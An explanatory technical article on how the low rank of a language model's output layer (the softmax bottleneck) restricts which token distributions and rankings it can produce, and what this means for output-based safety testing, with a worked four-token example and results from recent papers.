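# How the rank of a language model's output layer limits what behavioral testing can reveal

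## How does a language model turn its internal state into token probabilities?

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a list of a few thousand numbers from the text so far, then turns that list into a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually well over 100,000 of them. A decoder, which is ordinary software outside the neural network, picks one token according to those probabilities. The model then repeats the process with that token added to the text.

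A language model turns its internal state, a short list of numbers, into token probabilities, a longer list, by multiplying it by a fixed matrix and then applying a formula that makes the results positive and makes them add up to 1. Everything that a user or a safety evaluator sees of the model's behavior has passed through this step. How much of the internal state can the outputs reveal? Which blind spots of output-based testing come from this step, and which come from other causes, such as too few samples or the wrong prompts?

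### The final hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that keep one vector for each token of the text and revise those vectors through dozens of layers. An operation called attention lets each vector incorporate information from the ones before it. By the last layer, the final token's vector can therefore reflect the whole text, and the model predicts the next token from that vector alone, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). The number of coordinates in the vector is the model's hidden size, d.

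Before the vector reaches the output layer, the model normalizes it. One common method, the root-mean-square norm, divides every coordinate by the square root of the average squared coordinate. For the vector (3, 4), the average square is 12.5 and its root is about 3.54, so the result is (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) gives the same result because its coordinates and its root are both ten times as large. This method keeps the vector's direction but sets its length to √d, where d is the number of coordinates, apart from a tiny correction that prevents division by zero. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, and some models add a learned offset. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, call the result the final hidden state, written h from here on.

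This step erases any information encoded in the length of the original vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) produce the same h, so even someone who knew h exactly could not tell which one it came from. The loss happens before the output layer, so it would occur with a vocabulary of any size.

### From hidden state to probabilities

The output layer, or unembedding, is a matrix W with one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the d coordinates of h. The model computes a token's score, or logit, by multiplying h coordinate by coordinate with that token's row and adding the products. The full list of logits is z = Wh. A token gets a high logit when h points in roughly the same direction as its row, and a longer row makes the logit higher still. The rows stay fixed after training, while h changes with each new piece of text. Some models also use W to convert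 input tokens into vectors. In models that use a separate matrix for this, according to *Representational Capacity* (2026), a token's input vector and output row are largely perpendicular, so the output rows deserve separate study.

In practice, V is much larger than d. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has a hidden size of 7,168 and a vocabulary of about 160,000, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the same hidden size and a vocabulary of about 128,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The gap is wider in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has a hidden size of 2,880 and a vocabulary of 201,088, or about 70 tokens for each coordinate of the hidden state (Miyashita, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, 2026).

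The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

Every probability comes out above zero, and a token's probability depends on all the logits, since they all enter the total.

An example model, small enough to check by hand, has a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and a hidden state h with two coordinates. It skips normalization, so h can be any pair of numbers. For h = (1, 0), the calculation is as follows.

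| Token | Row of W | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 53% | −0.63 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 20% | −1.63 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0.37 | 7% | −2.63 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 20% | −1.63 |

Token D's row is all zeros, so its logit is 0 for every h, but its probability still changes with h. At h = (0, 0), all four tokens have a probability of 25%. At h = (3, 0), token A takes so much of the total that D's probability falls to about 4.5%.

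The last column shows the natural logarithm of each probability. Evaluators often use log-probabilities because adding them up over the tokens of a text gives the log-probability of the whole text, and because very small probabilities are easier to read in this form.

### What the softmax ignores

Adding the same number c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The addition multiplies each exponential and their total by exp(c), and this factor cancels in the division. For example, logits of (1, 0, −1, 0) and (6, 5, 4, 5) give identical probabilities.

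Log-probabilities preserve those differences exactly. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)),

and the subtracted term is the same for every token, 1.63 in the example. A's log-probability exceeds B's by 1, just as its logit does. Someone who has all the log-probabilities can therefore subtract their average and obtain the logits, also with their average subtracted, which is how Finlayson and colleagues move from one to the other. Nothing is lost in the example, since its four rows add up to (0, 0) and its logits always average zero. In a real model the average logit is gone for good.

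The same cancellation works on the matrix W. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) subtract one vector from every row of W. For any h, this shifts all the logits by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged. They used this to compress the output layer of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to four bits per weight. They then compared its predictions with the original's by KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Ordinary rounding gave a divergence of 1.23, and shifting the rows before rounding reduced it to 0.35. Before rounding, the original and shifted matrices contained different numbers, but no test of outputs could have told them apart. This is a blind spot of behavioral testing in the strictest sense, but it is harmless because the model would behave identically with either matrix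 on any text.

In some models, the logits are not a purely linear function of h. Google's Gemma 4 passes its logits through a curve that flattens extreme values before the softmax. Shifting every row of W by the same vector then changes the probabilities, so Kadav and colleagues had to add the shared amount back to the logits before applying the curve. Adding the same amount to every logit after the curve still leaves the probabilities unchanged.

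### Rank and singular directions

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Choosing columns instead gives the same number. W has only d columns, so its rank is at most d, no matter how many tokens are in the vocabulary.

The rank in the example is 2 because the rows of A and B are independent, C's row is the negative of their sum, and D's row is zero. If h = (x, y), the logits are (x, y, −x−y, 0), so two free numbers determine all four scores. Kimi K3 computes about 160,000 scores from 7,168 numbers in the same way. Such a model therefore cannot produce most lists of scores or most probability distributions over its vocabulary. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) calls this restriction by its common name, the "softmax bottleneck".

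The rank of W is the number of independent directions in which moving h changes the logits, however slightly. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, measures how much they change. It finds d perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, called singular directions, and gives each a number called its singular value. Moving h one unit along a singular direction moves the list of logits by a distance equal to its singular value.

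The example has two such directions. A step of length 1 along the diagonal (1, 1) raises the logits of A and B by 0.71 each and lowers C's by 1.41, so the logit vector moves a distance of √3, about 1.73. The same step along the other diagonal, (1, −1), raises A by 0.71, lowers B by 0.71 and leaves C unchanged, so the logit vector moves a distance of exactly 1. The output layer amplifies a change along the first diagonal 1.73 times as much as an equal change along the second. The rest of the model determines how far h moves in either direction.

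Real output layers can be much more lopsided. Miyashita decomposed three of them and found that the largest singular value of Gemma-2-2B's is 410 and the next is 107. In gpt-oss-120b, the values decline more gradually, from 21.8 and 11.4 to 5.1 for the twentieth, and the strongest direction mostly affects punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and". Miyashita decomposed each matrix without first subtracting the average row. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so part of a very large first value may have no effect on them. This problem doesn't arise in the example, because its rows already average zero.

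### From probabilities to a token

The decoder then picks a token using these probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, which is A in the example. Most chat systems sample instead. To sample, the decoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. A's piece runs from 0 to 0.53, B's from 0.53 to 0.73, C's from 0.73 to 0.80, and D's from 0.80 to 1. The decoder then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose piece contains it, so a draw of 0.6 produces B.

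Operators usually adjust the distribution before sampling a token. Temperature divides all the logits by a constant. At temperature 0.5, the example's logits double, so A rises to 78% and C drops to 1.4%. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability of at least p, then rescales their probabilities. With p = 0.9, the example keeps A, B and D, which together hold 93%, and C can no longer appear.

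A tester who reads only samples is therefore testing the model and the decoder together. According to its notes on Hugging Face, Moonshot ran Kimi K3's single-step benchmarks at a top-p of 0.95, which removes the least likely tokens before sampling, so graders could not see them. It did not truncate the distribution for agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. Hydari and Iqbal describe how one different token in such a task can lead to a different tool call, whose result then affects everything the agent does next.

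### Four levels of access

What an evaluator can learn from all this depends on where along the path they can look.

| Level of access | What it gives in the example, for h = (1, 0) | Behavioral testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | One token per draw, most often A | Yes |
| Log-probabilities of the top few tokens | For the top three: A −0.63, B −1.63, D −1.63 | Yes |
| Full log-probabilities | The values for all four tokens | Yes |
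| Internal states | h itself, and the vectors in earlier layers | No |

Behavioral testing here means judging a model by its outputs, whether text or probabilities, without reading its internal states. Full log-probabilities count as outputs, even though an evaluator who also knows the output matrix W can often compute the internal state h from them.

Each level gives the evaluator less information than the next. With only sampled text, the evaluator has to estimate probabilities by sampling repeatedly. A hundred draws from the example would produce C about seven times, but four or ten would not be surprising. The top three log-probabilities are enough to calculate C's probability in the example, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, the same subtraction gives only the combined probability of all the tokens left out, not the probability of each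 one.

People who have a model's weights on their own machines have access to all four levels. Everyone else depends on the developer's API, which lets outside programs send prompts and receive answers, and most APIs offer little beyond text. In late 2025, Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to give out log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. Users of those models could extend a short list of log-probabilities to the full one because the API let them add a chosen amount to any token's logit. They could raise an unlisted token's logit enough to move it onto the list, read its new log-probability and calculate the original.

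The shortage affects AI developers too. To test how well its new base model predicted the company's internal documents and code, DeepSeek needed the log-probability of every token in those existing texts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that such tests are impossible through other companies' APIs, so DeepSeek mainly compared the new model with its own earlier models.

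## Which probability distributions can the output layer not produce?

In the four-token example, a hidden state h = (x, y) gives the logits (x, y, −x−y, 0). The logits of A, B and C always add up to zero, and D's logit is always zero. Exponentials turn sums into products, and the softmax divides every term by the same total, so the four probabilities satisfy one equation for every h:

pA × pB × pC = pD³

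At h = (1, 0), both sides of the equation are about 0.0076. For the distribution (40%, 40%, 10%, 10%), the left side is 0.016 and the right side is 0.001, so no hidden state can produce it. The closest distribution the output layer can produce, measured by KL divergence, gives A and B 36.5% each, C 6.5% and D 20.5%, which is about twice D's intended probability. Different rows in W would give a different equation, which would rule out other distributions but might allow this one.

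### Why a better network cannot remove the limit

The layers before the output layer compute h. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved that even a larger network cannot always compute h well enough to match the text. They did this by considering many contexts together, where a context is the text before the token to predict.

The hidden states for N contexts form a matrix H with N rows and d columns. Multiplying H by the transpose of W gives the matrix of logits, HWᵀ, with one row per context and one column per token. Each row of HWᵀ is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W, and the weights are the coordinates of that context's hidden state h. The matrix of logits therefore has rank at most d, no matter how many contexts and tokens it covers.

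Each row of log-probabilities is the corresponding row of logits minus a single number. Repeating each number across its row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of (1, 1, …, 1), so its rank is 1. Subtracting this matrix from the logits can raise the rank by at most 1, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1.

The true log-probabilities of the next token in the same N contexts form a second matrix. If the model were right in every context, the two matrices would be identical and have the same rank. So if the true matrix has a rank above d + 1, the model must be wrong in at least one context.

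A language with four tokens and four contexts illustrates the theorem. In each context, a different token has a 70% chance of coming next, and the other three have a 10% chance each. The four-by-four matrix of log-probabilities has rank 4, but a model with two hidden coordinates can only produce a matrix of rank 3 or less. So no such model can match the probabilities in all four contexts, whatever its W and however many layers it has.

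Yang and colleagues also proved a converse. If adding a suitable constant to each row of the true matrix brings its rank down to d or less, a flexible enough network can match it exactly. If no constants do this, the network must make an error somewhere, but the theorem does not give the error's size, which could be too small to matter. The theorem also assumes that every token has a true probability above zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Yang and colleagues only hypothesized that the matrix for real language has a rank of many thousands, which is an empirical question.

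### Counting the equations

The equation in the example comes from the fact that the rows of W for A, B and C add up to three times the row for D. For any output layer, if a list of weights, one per token, adds up to zero and the weighted sum of W's rows is also zero, then the weighted sum of the log-probabilities is zero for every h. In the example, the weights are 1, 1, 1 and −3.

The V weights must meet d + 1 conditions, one for their total and one for each coordinate of the rows. That leaves at least V − 1 − d independent lists of weights, and each list gives one equation that every distribution from the model satisfies. The example has 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 such list, and a model with d = 4,096 and V = 128,256 has 124,159. An unrestricted distribution over that vocabulary has 128,255 free numbers, and the model can adjust only 4,096 of them, about 3%.

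The gap between vocabulary size and hidden size has grown in some model families. According to Kadav and colleagues, the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models grew from 151,936 in 2023 to 248,320 in Qwen3.5-4B, which has a hidden size of 2,560. That model's output distributions satisfy at least 245,759 equations.

Some models add a fixed learned number, called a bias, to each token's logit. The weighted sums then equal fixed constants instead of zero, but the number of equations stays the same. A distribution can break all 124,159 equations and still be very close to one that satisfies them, so the count doesn't measure distance.

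### Rankings that cannot occur

The limit also rules out some orderings of the tokens. In the example, the logits of A, B and C add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative. D's logit is always zero, so D can never be the most or least probable token. This rules out 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four tokens, six with D first and six with D last. The other 12 all occur for some h. For example, h = (3, −1) gives the order A, D, B, C.

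Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) explain in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that the number of possible rankings, 12 in this example, depends only on V and d, while the values in W determine which rankings are possible. Adding a bias raises the number to 18. Ten tokens can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Without a bias, two hidden coordinates allow 90 of these rankings, five allow 128,288, eight allow about 2.9 million, and nine allow them all.

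### Tokens that can never come first

D is unargmaxable, meaning that no hidden state can make it the single most probable token. By the equation above, D's probability is the geometric mean of the other three probabilities, the cube root of their product. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so D's probability is at most a third of the others' total, and therefore at most 25%. It reaches 25% only at h = (0, 0), where all four tokens tie.

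Greedy decoding never picks D unless a tie-breaking rule favors it. Sampling at h = (1, 0) picks D in about one draw in five. A tester who used greedy decoding would therefore miss a token that users of a sampling chatbot often see.

In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) traced the problem to the positions of the rows. If each row of W is plotted as a point, the convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. In the example, it is the triangle with corners A, B and C, and D lies inside it. Any point inside the hull is a weighted average of the corners, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its logit is the same weighted average of the corners' logits for every h. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged, so some other token always scores at least as high.

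Conversely, a token whose row is a corner of the hull can be the most likely token. Some flat boundary separates that corner from all the other points, and an h perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the corner's side, gives the token the highest logit. Making h longer moves the token's probability toward 100%.

A low rank allows unargmaxable tokens but does not guarantee them. Moving C's row to (−1, 0) and D's to (0, −1) puts the four tokens at the corners of a square. At h = (1.63, 0), A gets 70%, B and D get 13.7% each, and C gets 2.7%. The model can give any of the four tokens 70% by rotating h. This matches the top token in all four contexts of the tiny language above but gets the remaining probabilities wrong, as the theorem implies. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove more generally that, with two or more hidden coordinates and a vocabulary of any size,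 some choice of weights brings the top token's probability as close as desired to the correct value.

In small trained models, many words ended up inside the hull. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey trained recurrent networks, an older design than transformers, on Wikipedia text. Using an approximate test, they found 6,155 interior words in a network with 50 hidden coordinates and 2,064 in one with 200. They then recorded the highest probability that the larger network gave each word on the training text. Among the 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities, the average peak was about 0.1%, compared with 99% for the corresponding 500 words outside the interior set.

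### Checks on real models

Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test for whether a token t can ever have the highest logit. They look for an h for which t's logit exceeds each of the other V − 1 logits. These inequalities form a linear program, so a solver can either find such an h or prove that none exists. Solving one for every token would take too long, so they first try a faster search. They set h equal to t's own row and check which token has the highest logit. If it is another token, they reflect h across the boundary where the two logits are equal and check again, up to 2,500 times. They use the solver only for tokens where this search fails.

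They tested seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and 143 translation models. None of the language models had any unargmaxable tokens, and the shortcut settled nearly every token in one step. Thirteen of the translation models had some, all from one collection with 512 hidden coordinates. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments. Only two were recognizable word stems, the English "erecti" and most of the Russian word for "preliminary", and the models had other ways to spell both. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running the same code on two more transformers and finding no unargmaxable tokens.

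Unargmaxable tokens are rare largely because the output layer has high dimension. In three dimensions, many points in a large random set lie inside the set's convex hull, but in thousands of dimensions almost every point is a corner of the hull, so almost every token can be the most likely one. Grivas and colleagues expect no unargmaxable tokens among 10,000 tokens with random rows once d passes about 30.

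Newer models differ mainly because some of their tokens have identical or nearly identical rows in W. Two tokens with the same row always get the same probability, so neither can be the single most probable token. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (Pappalardo, 2026) counted such tokens along with those inside the hull, both in the original W and after rounding W to eight bits per weight, a common way to shrink a model.

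| Model | Unargmaxable tokens in the original W | Added by rounding to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 264 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 287 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | at most 1,401 | 834 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,233, of which 2,212 are exact duplicates | 0 |

Rounding moves rows onto a grid, so rows that were almost equal become identical. In the Llama models, nearly all the affected tokens are reserved codes that ordinary text never uses. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they include 550 of the 2,550 Thai tokens, yet the model's score on a Thai reading test did not fall. Under harsher rounding, to three bits, the rows for GPT-2's digits merged, and in 400 documents Pappalardo found 52 places where the original model had picked the right digit and the rounded model could not.

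Results about which tokens are unargmaxable hold only for the exact W tested. Several popular compression tools leave the output layer's weights at 16 bits, so they add few or no unargmaxable tokens, but the widely used GGUF file format rounds those weights. If an evaluator tests the original model and ships a GGUF copy, the shipped model has a different set of reachable tokens from the one tested.

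### What it means when a token never appears

A token that never appears in a million greedy answers may be unargmaxable, but it usually isn't. The tester may not have used prompts whose answers need it, or the network may never produce the hidden states that would give it the highest score, even though such states exist. If the answers are sampled instead, a top-p cutoff can also remove the token.

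A model may still be able to produce a token that never appears in testing. In an example from Pappalardo, a 4-bit compression tool that leaves the output layer alone changed 29% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's greedy choices on 500 documents, and 1,842 tokens that the original model had produced no longer appeared. None of those tokens had become impossible, because the output layer was unchanged.

Tokens that the model hardly saw in training are the most common source of confusion. Developers often choose the vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another, so some tokens almost never occur in training. Their rows tend to stay short and close together, near the middle of the hull. In Llama-3.2-1B, the length of a token's row alone almost perfectly predicted whether rounding would make it unargmaxable. However, a row near the middle can still be a corner of the hull rather than a point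 inside it.

Some well-known examples in GPT-2 are " externalTo" and " TheNitrome". The Alignment Forum post *a mechanistic explanation for solidgoldmagikarp like tokens* separates "unspeakable" tokens, which can never be the most probable, from "hard-to-speak" ones, which are most probable only when h points somewhat away from their own row. A network that was never trained to produce such a token is unlikely to produce an h in that direction. The post first classed many of GPT-2's odd tokens as unspeakable, but a later notice at its top reports a bug and says that fewer of them probably are. Grivas and colleagues found no unspeakable tokens in GPT-2, and neither did Pappalardo, so these tokens are very likely just hard to speak.

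A tester with the weights can run the linear program to check whether a token is unargmaxable. If it is, greedy decoding will not choose that token on any prompt, except possibly in a tie. No number of samples could guarantee this. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), an earlier paper by Finlayson and colleagues, points out that the set of possible logit vectors, which outsiders can work out from enough outputs, can replace the weights in this test. This set determines the rows of W up to a change of coordinates, which keeps interior points inside the convex hull.

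Even this guarantee applies only to the token itself, not to its meaning. In Wikipedia text, the character strings of Qwen's 550 unargmaxable Thai tokens occur about 465,000 times, mostly inside longer words, and the tokenizer encodes them with other tokens every time. A model that cannot pick the single token for a dangerous chemical can still write the chemical's name with other tokens. An unargmaxable token is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot say something harmful.

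### Reading the output matrix directly

Someone with the weights can also examine W without running the model. Miyashita listed the tokens that each strong singular direction promotes most. In gpt-oss-120b, one direction promotes software terms such as "Dependencies" and "Errors". In Gemma-2-2B, two directions promote English words printed with the long s, which went out of use around 1800. This suggests that Google trained the model on many scanned old books. Several directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B promote words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print.

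Miyashita also scored each token by how strongly its row takes part in the singular directions, giving stronger directions more weight. Low scores suggest that the model rarely saw a token in training. In gpt-oss-120b, 9,819 tokens, or 4.9% of the vocabulary, fell below the chosen cutoff. They included unused codes, Chinese gambling spam and a token that users had already reported for causing erratic answers. Miyashita has not checked the method against labeled lists of such tokens, and the method cannot distinguish a harmless rare word from a dangerous one.

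Miyashita proposes this inspection as a routine safety check before release. Inspecting W shows which tokens rise together when h moves in a given direction, but not how often h moves that way, so it does not support Miyashita's further claim that it shows what a model is most likely to say. In Miyashita's own comparison, the groups of tokens in Gemma-2-2B were virtually the same before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, although that training changes how a model responds. The offensive groups in Qwen also remained after such training, but this does not show that the assistant uses those words. A tester can use inspection to choose which words to try to elicit, but still has to run the model to find out whether it produces them.

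### Output layers that lift the limit

Yang and colleagues, who proved the theorem, also proposed replacing the single softmax with a mixture of softmaxes. The network computes several hidden states instead of one, applies the same W and the softmax to each, and averages the resulting distributions with weights that it also computes. In the example, h = (2.06, −2.06) gives (78.7%, 1.3%, 10%, 10%), and h = (−2.06, 2.06) gives the same with A and B swapped. Averaging the two equally gives (40%, 40%, 10%, 10%), the distribution that a single softmax could not produce.

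The averaging has to happen after the softmax, because averaging the hidden states first gives another hidden state with the same rank limit. On a dataset with a vocabulary of 10,000, Yang and colleagues measured a rank of 400 for the log-probabilities of an ordinary model with d = 400. A mixture of 15 softmaxes with d = 280 reached a rank of 9,981. It also predicted the test text better than earlier models of similar size.

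Even with a higher rank, the mixture cannot produce every distribution. It computes all its hidden states and weights from a single vector, so the number of coordinates in that vector still limits how many numbers it can adjust independently at each step. Unargmaxable tokens also remain unargmaxable in the mixture. In the example, D's probability never exceeds the average of the other three in any component, and averaging the components preserves that, so D still cannot be the most probable token.

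The mixture also takes a lot of computation, because the output layer is already a large matrix and the model has to use it once per component. In Yang and colleagues' tests, training with 15 components took 1.9 to 6.4 times as long. Other proposals apply a nonlinear function to the logits, which takes less computation.

None of these designs has displaced the plain softmax. In March 2026, Godey and Artzi observed that even newly proposed language model architectures with very different inner layers still end in one linear map and a softmax. Two likely reasons are that the alternatives need extra computation and that representing the top token's probability does not require a high rank. More generally, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested many changes to the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* and found that most brought no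 meaningful improvement.

Godey and Artzi argue that earlier designs addressed the wrong problem. During training, the error in each prediction is a list of V numbers, which the output layer must compress to d numbers before the rest of the network can learn from it. They found that this compression loses 95% to 99% of the error signal, measured by its length as a vector. Mixtures and nonlinear functions raise the rank of the outputs but still pass the error signal back through d numbers.

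*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes a newer design in which the model can also copy a token from an earlier position in the text. The final distribution mixes the ordinary softmax with the copying probabilities, using a weight that the model computes at each step. Since the tokens available to copy change with every text, the fixed rows of W do not restrict them. If D had appeared earlier in the text, such a model could give it a probability of 90%. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, adding copying improved predictions at every size, including for tokens that the model did not copy, and it increased computation by about 3% in the largest model.

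## Does the limit change the tokens a model is likely to produce?

The limit mostly does not change which tokens a model is likely to produce. The equations that a model's output distributions must satisfy involve the log-probabilities of all V tokens, and an unlikely token can matter as much in them as a likely one. Lowering a token's probability from one in a hundred million to one in a billion changes its log-probability by 2.3, but nobody reading sampled text would notice. A model can therefore satisfy the equations by giving thousands of unlikely tokens the wrong probabilities while keeping those of the likely tokens almost right. The better reason to worry about the limit is that it may make a model harder to train.

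### Two coordinates are enough for the top token

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi prove their result about the top token with a simple construction. They give h two coordinates and place the V rows of W at different points on a circle of radius 1. For each context, they point h at the row of the token that should be most likely, then change h's length to set that token's probability.

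If h has length α, the chosen token's logit is α. Every other token's logit is α times the cosine of the angle between its row and the chosen token's row, so it is smaller whenever α > 0. At α = 0, every token has probability 1/V, and as α grows, the chosen token's probability rises continuously toward 1. The most probable of V tokens always has a probability of at least 1/V, so some α matches that probability exactly, or as closely as desired if it is 1. A model with more coordinates can do the same by setting the extra ones to zero. A low rank therefore need not change greedy answers.

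The construction is not practical. Suppose 100,000 tokens sit at equal distances around the circle and the top one should get 70%. Its nearest neighbors are 0.0036 degrees away, so h needs a length of nearly 800 million to give it that probability. Real models normalize h to a tiny fraction of that length, and in the 16-bit number formats that many of them use, many neighboring rows would round to the same values. The two nearest neighbors would also get about 15% each in every such context, whether or not they made sense there. A model needs more coordinates to also give the next most likely tokens the right probabilities.

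### How many likely tokens can be right at once?

In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even an output matrix of random numbers can give accurate probabilities to a rather large number of the top tokens at the same time. Their experiments on random and trained matrices support the result.

A rough calculation suggests that the limit has little effect on the most likely tokens. Choosing logits for m tokens gives m linear equations for the d coordinates of the hidden state h. If m is at most d and the tokens' rows in the output matrix are independent, some h solves them all, so the m tokens have exactly the right probabilities relative to one another. The only risk is that this h also raises the logits of other tokens. But random rows are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions, so an h built from 100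 of them has little effect on the rest.

If d = 4,096, V = 128,256 and the rows are random with length about 1, the 100 chosen tokens can be given logits of about 15, with small differences to set their relative probabilities. The other 128,156 tokens' logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.4, and those tokens together get less than 1% of the probability. With 200 chosen tokens, the others get about 6%. With 500, they get nearly 90% even with the best choice of logits, so this simple method fails.

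A trained matrix can do better than a random one, but Basri and Jacobs also derive bounds on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. The count cannot be much more than d, because h has only d adjustable numbers. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) prove in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that the exact threshold is half of d for tokens that should all be equally likely.

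*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of one model's token ranking another model's output layer could reproduce. The ranking covered all 100,352 tokens and came from Olmo 3 8B, an open model with d = 4,096. The output layer came from Olmo 3 8B Instruct, a version trained further as an assistant. A linear program searched for an h that would put the first k tokens in the same order and all the others below them. The search first failed at k = 2,481, so the Instruct output layer could reproduce the order of more than two thousand top tokens. The test did not check whether the Instruct model ever computes the h required.

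The same team tried to reproduce 100 rankings from Pythia 70M, a small research model with d = 512, using a random matrix of the same size. The random matrix did much worse, failing before the hundredth token. The trained matrices they tried came closer, probably because training on similar text places related words in similar positions.

The number of tokens that need accurate probabilities depends on the context. After "the capital of France is", one token may be enough. But Godey and Artzi found a noticeable number of contexts in web text where the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, exceeds 5, which is the entropy of a choice among about 150 equally likely tokens. A model with thousands of coordinates has enough to give that many tokens accurate probabilities, but a model with a few hundred may not.

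### Does natural language need a high rank?

Yang and colleagues hypothesized that the limit changes which tokens a model is likely to produce, because they doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could combine to produce the right predictions in every context. Their mixture of softmaxes raised the rank and improved predictions. This result fits the hypothesis but does not prove it, because the mixture also changed how the model computed its predictions and how it trained.

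Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, tried to measure the rank of language directly. They counted which tokens followed each sequence of four tokens in three text collections and arranged the probabilities in a matrix, with one row per sequence. They computed how well a matrix of lower rank could approximate it. A rank of 1,000 to 2,000 halved the approximation error, but the error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000, which is above the hidden size of most models.

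This measurement uses probabilities, but the output layer limits the rank of the logits. Suppose each of 50,000 contexts has a different next token that is certain to follow. The probability matrix then has rank 50,000, but the circle construction can approximate it as closely as desired with two coordinates. A high-rank probability matrix therefore does not necessarily require a high-rank output layer.

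Godey and colleagues also tested the output layer by freezing everything before it in several trained models and training new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Performance dropped noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the model's size. This may overstate the rank a model needs, because the frozen layers had learned to produce hidden states for a full-rank output layer. A network trained with a limited-rank output layer from the start could arrange its hidden states differently.

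*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, July 2026) reports a more direct test. It compares the next-token probabilities of Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters with the frequencies in their training text, a public collection called the Pile. If a string occurs 1,000 times in the Pile and "day" follows it 600 times, the empirical probability of "day" after that string is 60%. A model that could give any distribution in any context would minimize its training loss by matching these empirical probabilities exactly.

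Most long contexts occur only once, which makes the count trivial, so Izzo sampled similar numbers of contexts from groups defined by length and frequency. For each of the roughly 84,000 contexts in the sample, Izzo measured the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the empirical one, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. The distance was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match, for a fifth of the contexts, but it was large for many others.

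Izzo tested whether the output layer's rank could explain those gaps by removing the rest of the network. Each context got its own freely adjustable vector of 2,560 numbers, the hidden size of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and all the contexts shared one output matrix. Izzo trained the vectors and the matrix to match the empirical distributions, and they fit far more closely than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest. In this sample, then, a rank of 2,560 does not explain why the models failed to match their training text.

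The free fit covered only 84,000 contexts, while a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions during training, all with the same W. Izzo points out that these contexts occur about 254 billion times in the Pile, so the counts behind them are large. But each context requires only one distribution, however often it occurs. Izzo leaves open whether a rank of 2,560 would also be enough for a much larger sample of contexts.

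The free fit also stores a separate vector for every context, so it avoids the hardest part of a model's job, which is computing good vectors for contexts the model has never seen. A real network has to do this, and it may gain from departing from the counts, which are noisy for rare strings. Izzo's experiment therefore weakens the hypothesis of Yang and colleagues but doesn't show that the trained models could easily have done better.

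Random variation in training doesn't fully explain the gaps either. Izzo compared models of the same size that started from different random weights and were trained on the text in a different order. At larger sizes, these models were closer to one another than to the empirical distributions, so they shared much of their error. The gap was surprisingly large for common strings that many different tokens can follow, even though those strings' counts are reliable.

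### How the output layer filters the training signal

An output layer that can express the right distribution could still make it hard to learn. After each prediction in training, every token in the vocabulary gets an error equal to its predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the token that actually came next. Subtracting a small multiple of these errors from the logits would improve the prediction most directly.

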